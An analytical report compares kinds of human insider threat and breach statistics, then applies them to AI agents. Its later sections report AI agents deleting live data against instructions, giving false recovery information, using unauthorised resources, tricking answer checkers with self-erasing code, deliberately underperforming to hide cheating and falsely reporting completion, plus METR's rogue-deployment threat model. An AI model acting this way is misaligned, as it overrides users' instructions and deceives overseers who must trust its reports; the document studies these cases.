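Posey and Shoss attribute the 85% purely to the need to get work done, but "to get something I needed" could include a private need. The 3% is probably too low, because an employee who has stolen from the company has good reason not to tell a researcher. Even if the true figure were five times as high, malice would explain only a small minority of the violations. Posey and Shoss acknowledge that the study could not measure violations that employees failed to notice. It also counted broken rules rather than damage, so it doesn't show which kind of insider does the most damage to an organisation.

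Binghamton University's *Some employees more likely to adhere to information security policies than others* reports that organisations faced a higher risk of data breaches when their security policies ignored the realities of people's jobs. Subcultures within an organisation also influenced whether employees complied. The researchers recommended designing policies with the employees who would have to follow them.

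The difference between careless and deliberate violations can be small. Greitzer and colleagues cite research showing that people with a heavy mental workload tend to accept a lower standard of performance and drop some security steps, even critical ones. An exhausted employee who skips a check at the end of a shift may barely have decided to skip it.

### Wrongdoing on the employer's behalf

Some employees do wrong because they want to help the organisation. *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) studies unethical pro-organizational behaviour, meaning unethical acts by employees that could benefit their employer. Bingham's examples in a Brigham Young University article include lying to placate customers.

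Umphress and colleagues expected employees who identify strongly with their organisation, seeing its successes and failures as their own, to be more likely to act unethically for it. In two field studies, the effect of identification depended on how strongly employees believed that people repay good turns. Those who identified strongly were more likely to act unethically for the organisation if they also held this belief strongly.

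Umphress and Bingham's *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons* proposes a mechanism called neutralization, in which a person overlooks the moral content of an unethical act. For example, a salesperson who hides a fault from a buyer might think of it only as protecting the company's reputation and not consider that it is a lie.

This differs from deliberate non-malicious violation in the kind of rule broken and who is likely to suffer. An employee who shares a password to finish a report breaks the organisation's own rule, and the organisation bears the risk. A salesperson who lies breaks a wider moral or legal rule, possibly with a manager's approval, and the customer suffers first, though the organisation may suffer later if a customer or regulator finds out.

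Unethical pro-organizational behaviour can overlap with insider threats. For instance, an engineer might protect a contract by deleting failed safety tests from a company database before an inspection, against company policy. If this harmed the company, it would also be an insider incident, because the engineer used authorised access to do it. But most research on such behaviour is not about insider threats in the security sense, because acts like lying to a customer over the phone need no privileged access.

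Later researchers broadened the idea to unethical prosocial behaviour, which covers acts meant to help others that violate laws, social norms or standards of proper conduct. *Good intentions, bad behavior* (Mo, Lupoli and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on this behaviour at work. The act might help a coworker without benefiting the organisation.

### Five questions that separate the kinds

Renaud and colleagues argue that dividing insiders into malicious and unintentional is too coarse. They sort people by whether they know what to do, whether they comply, whether the harm is deliberate or incidental, and whose goals they serve. A further question, whether an outsider is directing the person, distinguishes compromised insiders. The table applies five such questions to one example of each kind. The lie to a customer is a generic example, and the others are real cases that Renaud and colleagues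 collected.

| Kind of insider and example | Did they know the rule? | Did they mean to break it? | Did they want harm? | Who was to benefit? | Was someone else directing them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Careless:** sends patients' health data to the wrong email address | Usually | No | No | The employer, through ordinary work | No |
| **Deliberate non-malicious violation:** emails a confidential spreadsheet home to work on it | Yes | Yes | No | The employee, and often the employer | No |
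| **Unethical behaviour on the organisation's behalf:** lies to placate a customer | Yes, though it may be a moral rule rather than a company one | Yes | Not to the employer | The employer | Usually not |
| **Malicious, for gain:** steals customers' credit card details to pay her bills | Yes | Yes | Not for its own sake | The employee | No |
| **Malicious, disgruntled:** hears he is going to be fired and resets the company's servers to factory settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody, unless revenge counts as a benefit | No |
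| **Compromised:** gives login details to a caller who is lying about who they are | Often | No | No | The caller | Yes, without realising it |

Unlike the careless employee, the thief and the employee who takes work home both break a rule on purpose. Neither wants harm for its own sake, but they differ in who is meant to benefit and at whose expense.

An insider who follows an outsider's directions can be malicious rather than compromised. Renaud and colleagues also describe an employee whom an outsider bribed to put malware on the employer's computers. This employee is malicious because they knowingly followed the outsider's directions for money. Coercion is harder to classify because an employee who acts under threat deliberately breaks a known rule, but may not want to cause harm or gain anything. If an attacker steals an employee's password and uses it, the employee may have done nothing,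 and the questions about intention apply to the attacker.

The answers can also be compared one at a time, which is useful for an AI agent that matches no human type completely. An agent might resemble the employee who takes work home in one respect and the deceived employee in another.

### Where the typologies disagree

Researchers disagree about how to classify employees who steal from the company over a long period. Renaud and colleagues put them in a category called "Misbehaver", together with negligent employees and those who use unauthorised workarounds. They reason that all of these people act for themselves and that the harm is a by-product. In most other lists, the thieves would count as malicious.

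Grouping thieves with employees who use workarounds is hard to defend, because theft causes someone a loss, whereas a workaround may never hurt anyone. A company can reduce workarounds by replacing an awkward procedure with an easier one, but this won't stop an employee from stealing card numbers. This difference in remedies is a serious problem for the category, because Renaud and colleagues built their taxonomy to match each kind of insider with a suitable remedy.

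Researchers also use the word "abuse" differently. *Going Beyond Deterrence* (2023) defines insider computer abuse as the "unauthorized and deliberate misuse" of an organisation's information resources by insiders. This definition doesn't require intent to harm, so the employee who took the spreadsheet home could count as an abuser. On Willison and Warkentin's continuum, that employee would be in the middle, and abuse is at the malicious end. Two studies of "computer abuse" may therefore be about different kinds of insider.

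Whistleblowers are also hard to classify. Renaud and colleagues give Edward Snowden, who passed secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) to journalists, as an example of a "Hero", someone who acts for society's benefit in the belief that their employer is behaving unethically. They still consider heroes insider threats from the employer's point of view, because heroes use their access for purposes the employer did not grant it for. They list Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who leaked information to the news site The Intercept, under "Outsider-insider", the type for contractors and vendors. But Snowden was also a contractor, so both could fit either type.

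The taxonomy defines some of its 19 types by motive, some by employment status and some by the act. It classes a former Cisco employee who deleted 16,000 accounts as an "Ex-Employee", but a fired employee who returned to destroy 21 gigabytes of data in revenge as "Violent".

Renaud and colleagues' strangest choice is to group Joshua Schulte, who was convicted of leaking classified CIA documents to WikiLeaks, with people who break rules accidentally. That broad category includes "Depleted" insiders, who are worn down by overwork or unjust treatment, and they use Schulte as their example because his trial revealed widespread bullying at his workplace. The bullying may help explain why he leaked the documents, but it doesn't make the leak accidental.

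Their criticism of the two-way split is still sound, but adding types makes a classification more precise only if each new type is defined by the same criteria as the others.

Few managers seem to use these typologies. Renaud and colleagues approached more than 3,000 senior executives on LinkedIn. Of the 154 who answered, 23 said they used insider typologies in their daily work. Executives who care about the subject were probably more likely to reply, so the share among all executives may be lower.

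### Why intent is hard to establish

An organisation can often answer some of the five questions from its records. Training records may show whether an employee had learned a rule, and emails or payments may show that an outsider was involved. The organisation has to infer from what the employee did and said whether they meant to break the rule, wanted harm or hoped to benefit someone.

The case of Terry Childs, a San Francisco network engineer, shows how far such inferences can diverge. Childs refused to hand over administrative passwords and argued that nobody else could look after the network properly. His refusal resembles wrongdoing on an employer's behalf if he sincerely believed this and so meant to benefit the city, but it looks more like a malicious act if he mainly wanted to keep control. Renaud and colleagues instead describe him as "Entitled", a category for people who become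 attached to the systems they run, and the refusal itself is consistent with all three descriptions.

Concealment is weak evidence of malice, because an employee who takes a forbidden shortcut may hide it just to avoid a reprimand. Preparation is stronger evidence. The administrator in CERT's most costly case tested his logic bomb three times after working hours, which is hard to explain as an accident or a shortcut.

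Asking employees has limits too, even when they are honest. In Purdue University's *When helping crosses a line*, Elizabeth Umphress explains that people often don't regard well-meant misconduct as unethical and experience it as "being a good teammate". It often consists of small acts such as softening numbers or failing to mention bad news. Organisations sometimes reward the results, so a manager may have little reason to ask how a sales target was met.

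Even whether someone knew a rule can be contentious. Renaud and colleagues describe a company that lost thousands of pounds when an employee fell for a phishing attack. The company sued the employee for the money, but the judge found that it had not trained the employee adequately and dismissed the case. They also mention a local politician in Tennessee who refused security training and whose email access the city's IT director then removed. Both people might have been equally ignorant of a given rule, but only the politician had refused to learn.

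Short case descriptions make the problem worse. The Boeing employee who emailed the spreadsheet home also showed it to his wife. Renaud and colleagues place him with people who intentionally misuse their privileges to make their work easier. Their one-sentence account would also fit a man who had never read the policy, and he would be a careless insider. Greitzer and colleagues admit a similar uncertainty about unintentional incidents, since some are not completely free of malice and investigators can't always identify the people involved. Anyone who counts incidents by intent has to make such judgements, often from a few lines in an incident report.

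## How common is privilege misuse in breach reports, and what do the figures measure?

Analysts at the US telecommunications company Verizon make judgements like these about thousands of incidents a year. The company's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 and draws on almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurance brokers. In the report, 766 of the 22,624 confirmed breaches (3.4%) were privilege misuse.

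Over a similar period, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, found about 21 insider incidents a year at each organisation in its sample. The two results are compatible because Verizon and Ponemon count different events and divide by different totals.

### How Verizon codes an incident

Verizon records incidents in a scheme called VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, which anyone can use for free. An analyst fills in four main fields:

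- **Actor:** who caused the incident. An actor is external, internal or a business partner.
- **Action:** what the actor did. The seven categories are hacking, malware, social attacks such as phishing, misuse, error, physical acts such as theft, and environmental events such as floods.
- **Asset:** what the action affected, such as a server, a laptop or a person.
- **Attribute:** what the asset lost, which can be confidentiality, integrity or availability.

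An incident is any event that compromises at least one of those three attributes. A breach is an incident in which someone unauthorised is confirmed to have received data.

Suppose a database administrator emails the customer table to a personal account to finish a report at home. The analyst would record an internal actor, misuse, a server and a loss of confidentiality, and would count the event as a breach. If the administrator deleted the table in revenge, the actor and action would be the same, but the loss would be one of availability. The deletion would count as an incident but not a breach, so the 3.4% would exclude it. Many of CERT's sabotage cases were deletions of this kind. Of the 1,141 incidents of privilege misuse that Verizon recorded, 375 involved no confirmed disclosure.

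VERIS's *Threat Actions* defines misuse as using entrusted resources or privileges "for any purpose or manner contrary to that which was intended", whether maliciously or not. Unlike a hacker, who obtains access illegitimately, someone who commits misuse received access from the organisation. Error covers things people do, or fail to do, "incorrectly or inadvertently", and excludes intentional acts that later prove unwise. An employee who knowingly breaks a rule to save time has therefore committed misuse, even if they meant no harm.

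Privilege misuse is also the name of one of Verizon's incident patterns, which are groups of similar incidents. In Verizon's 2019 *Insider Threat Report*, the pattern included every incident with misuse as an action. A few of these involve outsiders, for example those who collude with an employee.

"Internal actor" is a much wider category than privilege misuse because it includes people who made mistakes. Verizon found internal actors in 12% of breaches, or roughly 2,700. It classified 1,750 of these as miscellaneous errors, such as sending records to the wrong recipient, so most of the breaches in the 12% figure were accidents.

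VERIS also defines insiders more narrowly than CERT, whose definition includes people with past access. VERIS's *Actor Variables*, a 2014 list of permitted values, classifies former employees who no longer have access as external actors. If a former employee uses an account that is still active, the action counts as misuse. The network manager who returned through secret accounts after his dismissal is one of CERT's clearest insider cases, but an analyst using VERIS would probably record him as an external actor and his action as hacking.

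### Motives and data

In the 2026 edition of Verizon's report, convenience was a motive in 60% of privilege misuse breaches and financial gain in 33%. Espionage and grudges were each a motive in 4%, and fun in 2%. The figures add up to more than 100% because one breach can have several motives. Verizon's example of convenience is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home, which is a deliberate but non-malicious violation.

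Personal data was involved in 60% of these breaches, "secrets" in 27%, internal material such as emails and plans in 25%, and other kinds of data in 35%.

Grudges are a far rarer motive in Verizon's breach figures than revenge was in CERT's sabotage cases. Much of the difference comes from how the cases were selected. CERT chose cases in which insiders intended harm, while Verizon's figures leave out destruction in which no data was disclosed. Neither source shows how often resentment motivates misuse in general.

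The motive figures also cover only breaches with a recorded motive, since Verizon leaves unknown values out of its calculations. This can make a sample much smaller. For example, Verizon's finding that 54% of the people who misused their privileges were ordinary end-users is based on 89 of the 766 breaches.

Verizon's *Privilege Misuse*, from the 2021 edition, describes most internal actors as motivated by greed rather than convenience. The later shift toward convenience may mean that employees have become more careless about company rules, but it could also come from better detection. Some of Verizon's contributors work in data loss prevention, which uses software to watch for sensitive files leaving a company. This software is well suited to catching an employee who emails a spreadsheet home.

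### Why the share has fallen

Privilege misuse has fallen from about 8% of breaches to less than half that share in two editions, but the number of such breaches has changed much less.

| Edition | All confirmed breaches | Share that were privilege misuse | Number that were privilege misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,626 | 8% | about 850 |
| 2025 | 12,195 | 6% | about 730 |
| 2026 | 22,624 | 3.4% | 766 |

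The totals for the first two editions come from ASIS International's *Verizon DBIR* (2024) and a Verizon press release (2025). The shares come from Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2025). The approximate numbers in the last column are the totals multiplied by the shares.

The total nearly doubled between the last two editions, partly because Verizon expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware groups and on public extortion and espionage campaigns. Ransomware groups, unlike employees who take a customer list to a new job, often publish the names of their victims, so their attacks are easy to collect in large numbers. Adding more ransomware cases lowers the insider share even if employees misuse their access as often as before.

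Verizon attributes some of the decline to changes in its contributors and in how well they can detect and report malicious insiders. The figures therefore provide little evidence that misuse has become less common.

Even the figures for the current share differ. The share is "just under 4%" in the 2026 report's text, but 3% on the cover and in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026). The cover and summary also give 7% for 2025, whereas the 2025 edition gave 6%. A total of about 20,000 breaches would produce the figure in the text, so that figure may exclude some breaches or use an earlier count.

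### What Ponemon counts

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) analyses 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. Ponemon interviewed 8,750 IT and security practitioners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*. The study sorts incidents by whether a negligent or mistaken insider, a malicious insider or a credential thief caused them.

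Credential thieves are usually outsiders, but *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) includes their attacks in its definition of an insider incident. Verizon would record such an attack as hacking by an external actor and would not count it in either the 12% or the 3.4%.

Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* reports the average annual cost per organisation:

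| Kind of incident | Annual cost per organisation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent or mistaken insider | $10.3 million | 53% |
| Malicious insider | $4.7 million | 24% |
| Credential theft | $4.5 million | 23% |

Organisations averaged 13.8 negligent incidents a year, at $747,107 per incident. Dividing 7,490 incidents by 354 organisations gives about 21 per organisation, which leaves roughly seven for malicious insiders and credential thieves together. Those seven cost $9.2 million, or about $1.25 million each. Negligence costs the most over a year because it is common, although a single negligent incident costs less than the average for the other two kinds.

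Cost figures, like shares, are easy to confuse because they measure different things. Carrier Management (2026) cites a 2025 study in which IBM put the average cost of one malicious insider incident at $4.92 million. Ponemon's similar figure of $4.7 million covers all the malicious incidents at one organisation in a year. IBM's study was also limited to data breaches, which are likely to be more expensive than the wider range of incidents in Ponemon's study.

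"Negligent" does not match Verizon's categories either. Infosecurity Magazine gives ignoring IT warnings as an example of negligence in the Ponemon study, but knowingly ignoring them to finish a job faster would fall under misuse in VERIS. Many of Verizon's convenience cases would probably count as negligence for Ponemon, so "misuse" and "malicious insider" do not cover the same group.

### The same hundred incidents under different definitions

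An invented set of 100 breaches shows how much the definition matters. In 50 of them, outsiders exploit software flaws without using an employee's account. In 30, outsiders log in with stolen employee passwords. Employees cause 14 by mistake, four by knowingly breaking a rule for convenience, and two by stealing data to sell.

| What counts as an insider breach | Breaches counted | Share of the 100 |
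|---|---|---|
| Employees who meant to gain at the company's expense | 2 | 2% |
| Verizon's privilege misuse | 2 + 4 | 6% |
| Verizon's internal actors | 2 + 4 + 14 | 20% |
| Ponemon's insider incidents | 2 + 4 + 14 + 30 | 50% |

All four percentages are correct. A company selling employee-monitoring software could truthfully advertise that half of these breaches were insider incidents, although only two of the 100 involved a malicious employee.

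Ponemon's study also has a different denominator, because it covers only insider incidents. It would leave out the first 50 breaches and report that 60% of the rest were credential theft and 4% were malicious. Those two percentages don't show how common insider incidents are among all breaches.

Counting stolen credentials would make a large difference in the real data too. Verizon found the use of stolen credentials in 36% of the breaches where analysts knew the specific action. Some of those credentials may have belonged to customers, and those cases would not meet Ponemon's definition. But adding even half of the stolen-credential breaches would more than double the 12%.

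### Who is missing from the samples

Verizon calls its dataset a "sample of convenience", meaning it consists of whatever cases its contributors happen to have. Verizon reports a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for breaches, but that margin covers only chance variation. Collecting more cases from the same contributors would not correct for the kinds of breach they rarely see.

In the 2025 edition, Verizon found that 29% of breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa originated inside the organisation, compared with 1% in Asia and the Pacific. Employees' behaviour is unlikely to differ that much between the two regions. Differences in who contributes data and which breaches organisations must report by law could explain much of the gap.

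The figures also omit undetected misuse. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of departing employees who had access to sensitive data, and reports that this simple check has caught numerous breaches in its dataset. An organisation without such a check may never learn of the same breach. Ransomware is much harder to overlook because the attackers demand payment.

In an appendix to the Verizon report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading its percentages as probabilities. The percentages describe organisations that suffered a breach, detected it and had it reported. The 3.4% is therefore not the chance that an organisation will suffer privilege misuse, let alone that a particular administrator will commit it.

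All 354 organisations in Ponemon's sample had experienced at least one material insider incident in the past year, according to Help Net Security. Including organisations with none would lower the $19.5 million average, so it doesn't represent what insiders cost a typical organisation.

The study's sponsor, DTEX, also has a financial interest in the result because it sells insider-risk products. The highlights page for Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026) advertises that companies with an insider-risk programme avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. Companies that can afford such a programme probably differ from the rest in other ways, so the programme may not account for all of the difference. Sponsorship doesn't show that anyone altered the data, but a definition that includes stolen passwords makes the problem look larger, which is in DTEX's commercial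 interest.

Verizon isn't a neutral observer either. Some of its cases come from paid client investigations, and it thanks three DTEX employees as research partners. Still, it describes privilege misuse as a relatively minor cause of breaches, which seems unlikely to help sell protection against insiders.

### Where an AI agent would be filed

Both studies discuss AI mainly as a tool that people use. Verizon analyses how 793 attackers used Anthropic's models, and how employees paste source code into AI services their employers have not approved. It comes closest to discussing agents as insiders when it advises companies to pay special attention to service and machine accounts because AI agents will probably use them. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* goes further, describing insider risk management and AI agent security as "quickly converging", but the three categories in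 the study that DTEX sponsored still describe employees and the people who deceive or steal from them.

VERIS does not require an actor to be human. Verizon's *Insider Threat Report* (2019) describes threat actors as "entities that cause or contribute to an incident", and the 2026 edition includes "Mother Nature" and random chance among external actors. But the 2026 edition describes internal actors as employees, contractors, interns and other staff, and the values for them in VERIS's *Actor Variables* are jobs such as cashier, security guard and system administrator. An analyst recording an AI agent as the internal actor would have to choose "Other".

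Choosing the VERIS action is harder. In *vcdb-merged.json*, a VERIS file of permitted values and short explanations, hacking consists of things "a person does at a keyboard" and malware of things "a program does". An AI agent that sends commands to a database is a program doing what a person does at a keyboard. Malware ordinarily means malicious software that runs without the owner's informed consent, so an agent that the company installed itself doesn't qualify.

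The table applies the published definitions to some invented events involving the company's maintenance agent.

| What happens | Likely category in VERIS | What makes the choice uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an address and sends customer records to the wrong person | Error | The analyst may name the employee who set up the agent as the actor |
| The agent switches off the nightly data checks so that the number of failures falls to zero | Error or misuse | It is error if the analyst sees a malfunction, and misuse if the agent counts as a trusted party that used its privileges for the wrong purpose |
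| The agent finds an administrator's password in a file and uses it to finish a task | Hacking | The company never granted this access, but the definition assumes a human actor |
| An employee connects the agent to the database against company policy, and it exposes records | Misuse by the employee | The record may not show that an agent was involved |
| An outsider hides instructions in a document, and the agent follows them and sends out data | Hacking by an external actor | The outsider deceived software, whereas social attacks in VERIS exploit people |

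The second event is the hardest to classify because VERIS separates error from misuse by intent. The agent did not switch off the checks by accident, as it might have by misreading a command. An analyst who calls this misuse must then choose a motive from a list that includes grudges, fear and financial gain. The list also includes "Unknown", "Other" and "Not Applicable", but "Not Applicable" is reserved for unintentional actions.

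Ponemon's study has no category for software that acts with its own credentials. An interviewee could count an incident caused by an AI agent as negligence by the employee who deployed it, or leave it out because no employee did anything wrong.

Some events would never reach either study. If the agent deletes live records and the company restores them from a backup an hour later, the operations team may log a system failure and not tell the security team. The loss of availability would meet Verizon's definition of an incident, but contributors can't report events they don't hear about.

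Searching existing breach data for AI agents would therefore undercount the incidents they cause. Some would be recorded as errors, some as misuse attributed to an employee, and others in an outage log. The lack of an "AI agent" category in a breach report is not evidence that agents rarely cause breaches. The Trellix survey avoided this problem by giving AI and autonomous systems their own category.

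VERIS would be fairly easy to extend to cover AI agents, because its maintainers keep the permitted values in a separate file that they can update more often than the scheme itself. They could add "AI agent" as a kind of internal actor, along with a field for whose credentials it used. They would also need a rule for telling an agent's error from its misuse, such as whether it did what it was attempting to do or did something else by mistake.

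Better records would show the number of incidents, but calculating a rate also requires the number of agents in use, which neither study measures. If companies had 10,000 agents and 50 incidents one year, and 40,000 agents and 100 incidents the next, incidents would have doubled while the rate per agent fell from 0.5% to 0.25%.

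## Which kind of insider do AI agents resemble in recorded incidents?

Breach reports have no category for AI agents, so the best evidence on how agents misuse access comes from individual incidents. In two of the best-known, people using an agent for their own work lost data, a company database in one case and emails in the other. Other incidents come from tests, where testers can often learn more because they can read the agent's reasoning.

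The five questions that separate kinds of human insider concern knowledge and intention, so both terms need definitions that can be checked against incident records. Here, an agent knows a rule if the rule is in the text it is working from when it acts. It intends to break the rule if its written reasoning mentions the rule and it then breaks it.

### A coding agent and a live database

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software from plain-English requests, deleted a live company database. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people starting software companies, was trying out the agent at the time. Fortune (2025), drawing on his social media posts, reports that the agent wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

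The agent was doing development work but could also change the live production database. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. The freeze was apparently an instruction, not a technical lock. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company was still building a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code.

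When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without authorisation, panicked when queries came back empty and violated his instructions. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also wrongly told him that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the data. Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's quick-start documentation describes the feature as reversing database changes, so he could have checked the agent's claim.

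The deletion is well established, because Masad publicly confirmed it and called it unacceptable. The evidence for the freeze and the agent's messages comes mainly from Lemkin's posts, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) presents the story as his claim.

The agent's explanation of its motives is the least reliable part of the record. When a language model has to explain an earlier command, it writes a plausible answer from the conversation so far, and it may have no access to whatever produced the command. A person might write "I panicked" in an apology, so the model could have written that whether or not anything like panic occurred. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge what the agent told him.

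Nobody has published the reasoning the agent wrote before it sent the delete command. If that reasoning mentioned the freeze, the incident was a deliberate violation. If the agent did not consider the freeze, or mistook the production database for a test copy, the incident was closer to carelessness. There is no sign that the agent was trying to do damage or that an outsider was directing it.

### Two dismissed employees who did the same thing

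Five months earlier, twin brothers in Virginia had also deleted live databases. Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the company discovered that Sohaib had a felony conviction and fired both brothers in an online meeting on February 18, 2025. They immediately began attacking its systems, write-protecting databases and then deleting about 96 of them over several hours.

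They also tried to hide what they had done, according to the indictment described in the Justice Department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*. About one minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, Muneeb allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. The indictment also alleges that the brothers discussed cleaning out their house in case the police searched it, and that someone wiped their company laptops before the brothers returned them.

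Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on April 15, 2026. On May 7, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing a firearm. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, a case page last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for December 16, 2026. The facts of this case are better established than those of the Replit case, although a guilty plea to four counts doesn't confirm every detail in the indictment.

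| | Replit's agent | The Akhter brothers |
|---|---|---|
| **Damage** | Deleted a live database, whose data the user recovered | Deleted about 96 databases of US government information |
| **Trigger** | Empty query results, by the agent's own account | Dismissal |
| **Access at the time** | Still authorised to use the system | No longer authorised |
| **Knowledge of the rule** | The user had told it about the freeze, but no record shows whether it took this into account | They knew they had been dismissed, and both had earlier convictions for computer crimes |
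| **Aim** | Unknown, with no sign that it wanted damage | To harm the company and its government customers |
| **Concealment** | Admitted the deletion when asked, but gave false information about recovery | Destroyed evidence |

The cases differ in what happened before and after the deletions, though the two database logs might look much alike. Write-protecting a database stops other people from changing it, so the brothers evidently expected someone to try to intervene. Nothing in the accounts of the Replit case suggests that the agent prepared for anyone to intervene.

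The agent came closest to concealment when it made the false statement about the rollback, but an error is the simpler explanation. The statement made the damage look permanent, while someone hiding a mistake usually makes the damage look smaller. It also didn't hide the deletion, because the agent had already admitted to that. According to The Register's headline, the service also "faked data", which would be better evidence of concealment if the agent did so to cover up a fault.

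The Akhter case closely fits CERT's model of sabotage, because dismissal was the trigger and the brothers had a history of breaking rules. In 2015 they had pleaded guilty to conspiring to break into a government computer, among other crimes. There was also a precursor on February 1, when Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had filed a discrimination complaint with a federal agency and gave the password to Muneeb. It was then used to open that person's email account.

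According to the indictment, Muneeb used stolen passwords to enrich himself before his dismissal, so he was a malicious insider acting for gain before he became a disgruntled one. A check of his record would have found many warning signs, but a similar check on Replit's agent would have found none, because it had no career, no reported earlier offences and no dispute with Lemkin.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

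In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, lost control of an agent called OpenClaw. Her job is to study how to make AI systems do what people intend, which helps explain why the story spread widely. Fortune (2026) describes her as the most talked-about person at Meta for a day.

OpenClaw was running on a Mac mini and had access to Yue's email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue then connected it to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

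Yue's explanation was context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the agent's software compresses earlier material so that the session can continue, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue said the agent lost her instruction in this process (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*, 2026).

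If that is right, the rule was no longer in the text the agent was working from when it deleted the emails. The closest human equivalent is an employee who forgets an instruction halfway through a long job. The weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox were weak evidence that the agent would follow the rule, since a small inbox may never have filled the context window.

Two details make this explanation less certain. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent continued despite repeated commands to stop. If those commands reached the model while it was still deleting, it disobeyed a new instruction. They may instead have waited in a queue until the agent finished its current step, and the published accounts don't establish which happened. Yue also said that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

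Afterwards the agent apologised and promised that it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. An employee would at least remember making such a promise, but the agent will have it in a later session only if its software stores the promise and puts it back into the context window.

All of these accounts come from Yue's own posts. The AI Incident Database also makes a weaker claim about the outcome than TechBriefly does, saying that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Still, Yue had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her professionally, and she was better placed than most users to diagnose the fault.

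### Agents that noted a rule and went on

Neither the Replit case nor the inbox case includes a published record of what the agent wrote before it acted, but tests often do. Many models produce a chain of thought, written reasoning that comes before an action and that people or software can read. In 80,000 Hours' video transcript *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rob Wiblin describes several cases from a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models.

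In one case, testers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a password for an account with an older model, GPT-3.5, and told it to use that model to solve a problem. The account had run out of credit. In its reasoning, Opus 4.6 acknowledged that it had been told to use GPT-3.5, then noted that the scoring covered only the output, not how it completed the task. It searched online, found someone offering a free AI model and used that.

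This incident clearly matches deliberate non-malicious violation, because the agent knowingly broke the rule to finish the job. An employee might do the same if the company's account with an approved supplier were empty. The harm in a test is slight, but a company that paid for results from one model and received results from another could make a bad decision based on them.

Other cases involve more deception. Anthropic found that a model gave up on solving a very hard cryptographic puzzle and instead tricked the program that checked the answers. The model designed its trick to erase itself afterwards in case anyone inspected the files. Its internal activity during this step included signals that Anthropic's researchers associate with strategic manipulation.

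Another model obtained the answer key for its own test. It then made its answer worse on purpose, reasoning that a perfect score might reveal to the human operator that it had cheated.

These two agents did more than hide a shortcut. They produced false work and used deception to try to get it accepted. An engineer who fakes a test result to earn a bonus is a malicious insider, because the engineer gains at the employer's expense. Whether the agents belong in the same category depends on whether a passing score counts as a gain for them.

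One partial explanation for this reward hacking is that training rewards answers that look right to the person or program checking them. Wiblin points out that each time a model cheats successfully in training, it becomes more likely to cheat again. On this account, an agent that deceives its checker has learned to produce whatever passes the check, and it need not want anything money could buy.

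The tendency to cheat is strongest when the task is too hard to do honestly. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the model before it. Posey and Shoss found that employees also knowingly broke more rules on stressful days. A model may have nothing like stress, but in both cases pressure to deliver made violations more common.

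### METR's collection of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. METR scored each incident on scales of overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Both scales run from staying within the bounds of the task to resisting an active human investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down.

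Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the transcripts and logs of its own activity. The cryptography case is consistent with this even though the trick erased itself, because deleting a file does not delete the record of the agent deciding to do so. The Akhters, by contrast, targeted the logs themselves when they tried to conceal their actions.

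METR collected the incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR was mainly concerned with a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it hard to shut down.

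METR defines motive as whether agents might attempt harmful actions. In criminal investigations of people, motive usually means a reason, such as revenge or debt. An agent can have a motive in METR's sense without a grievance or any lasting goal of its own.

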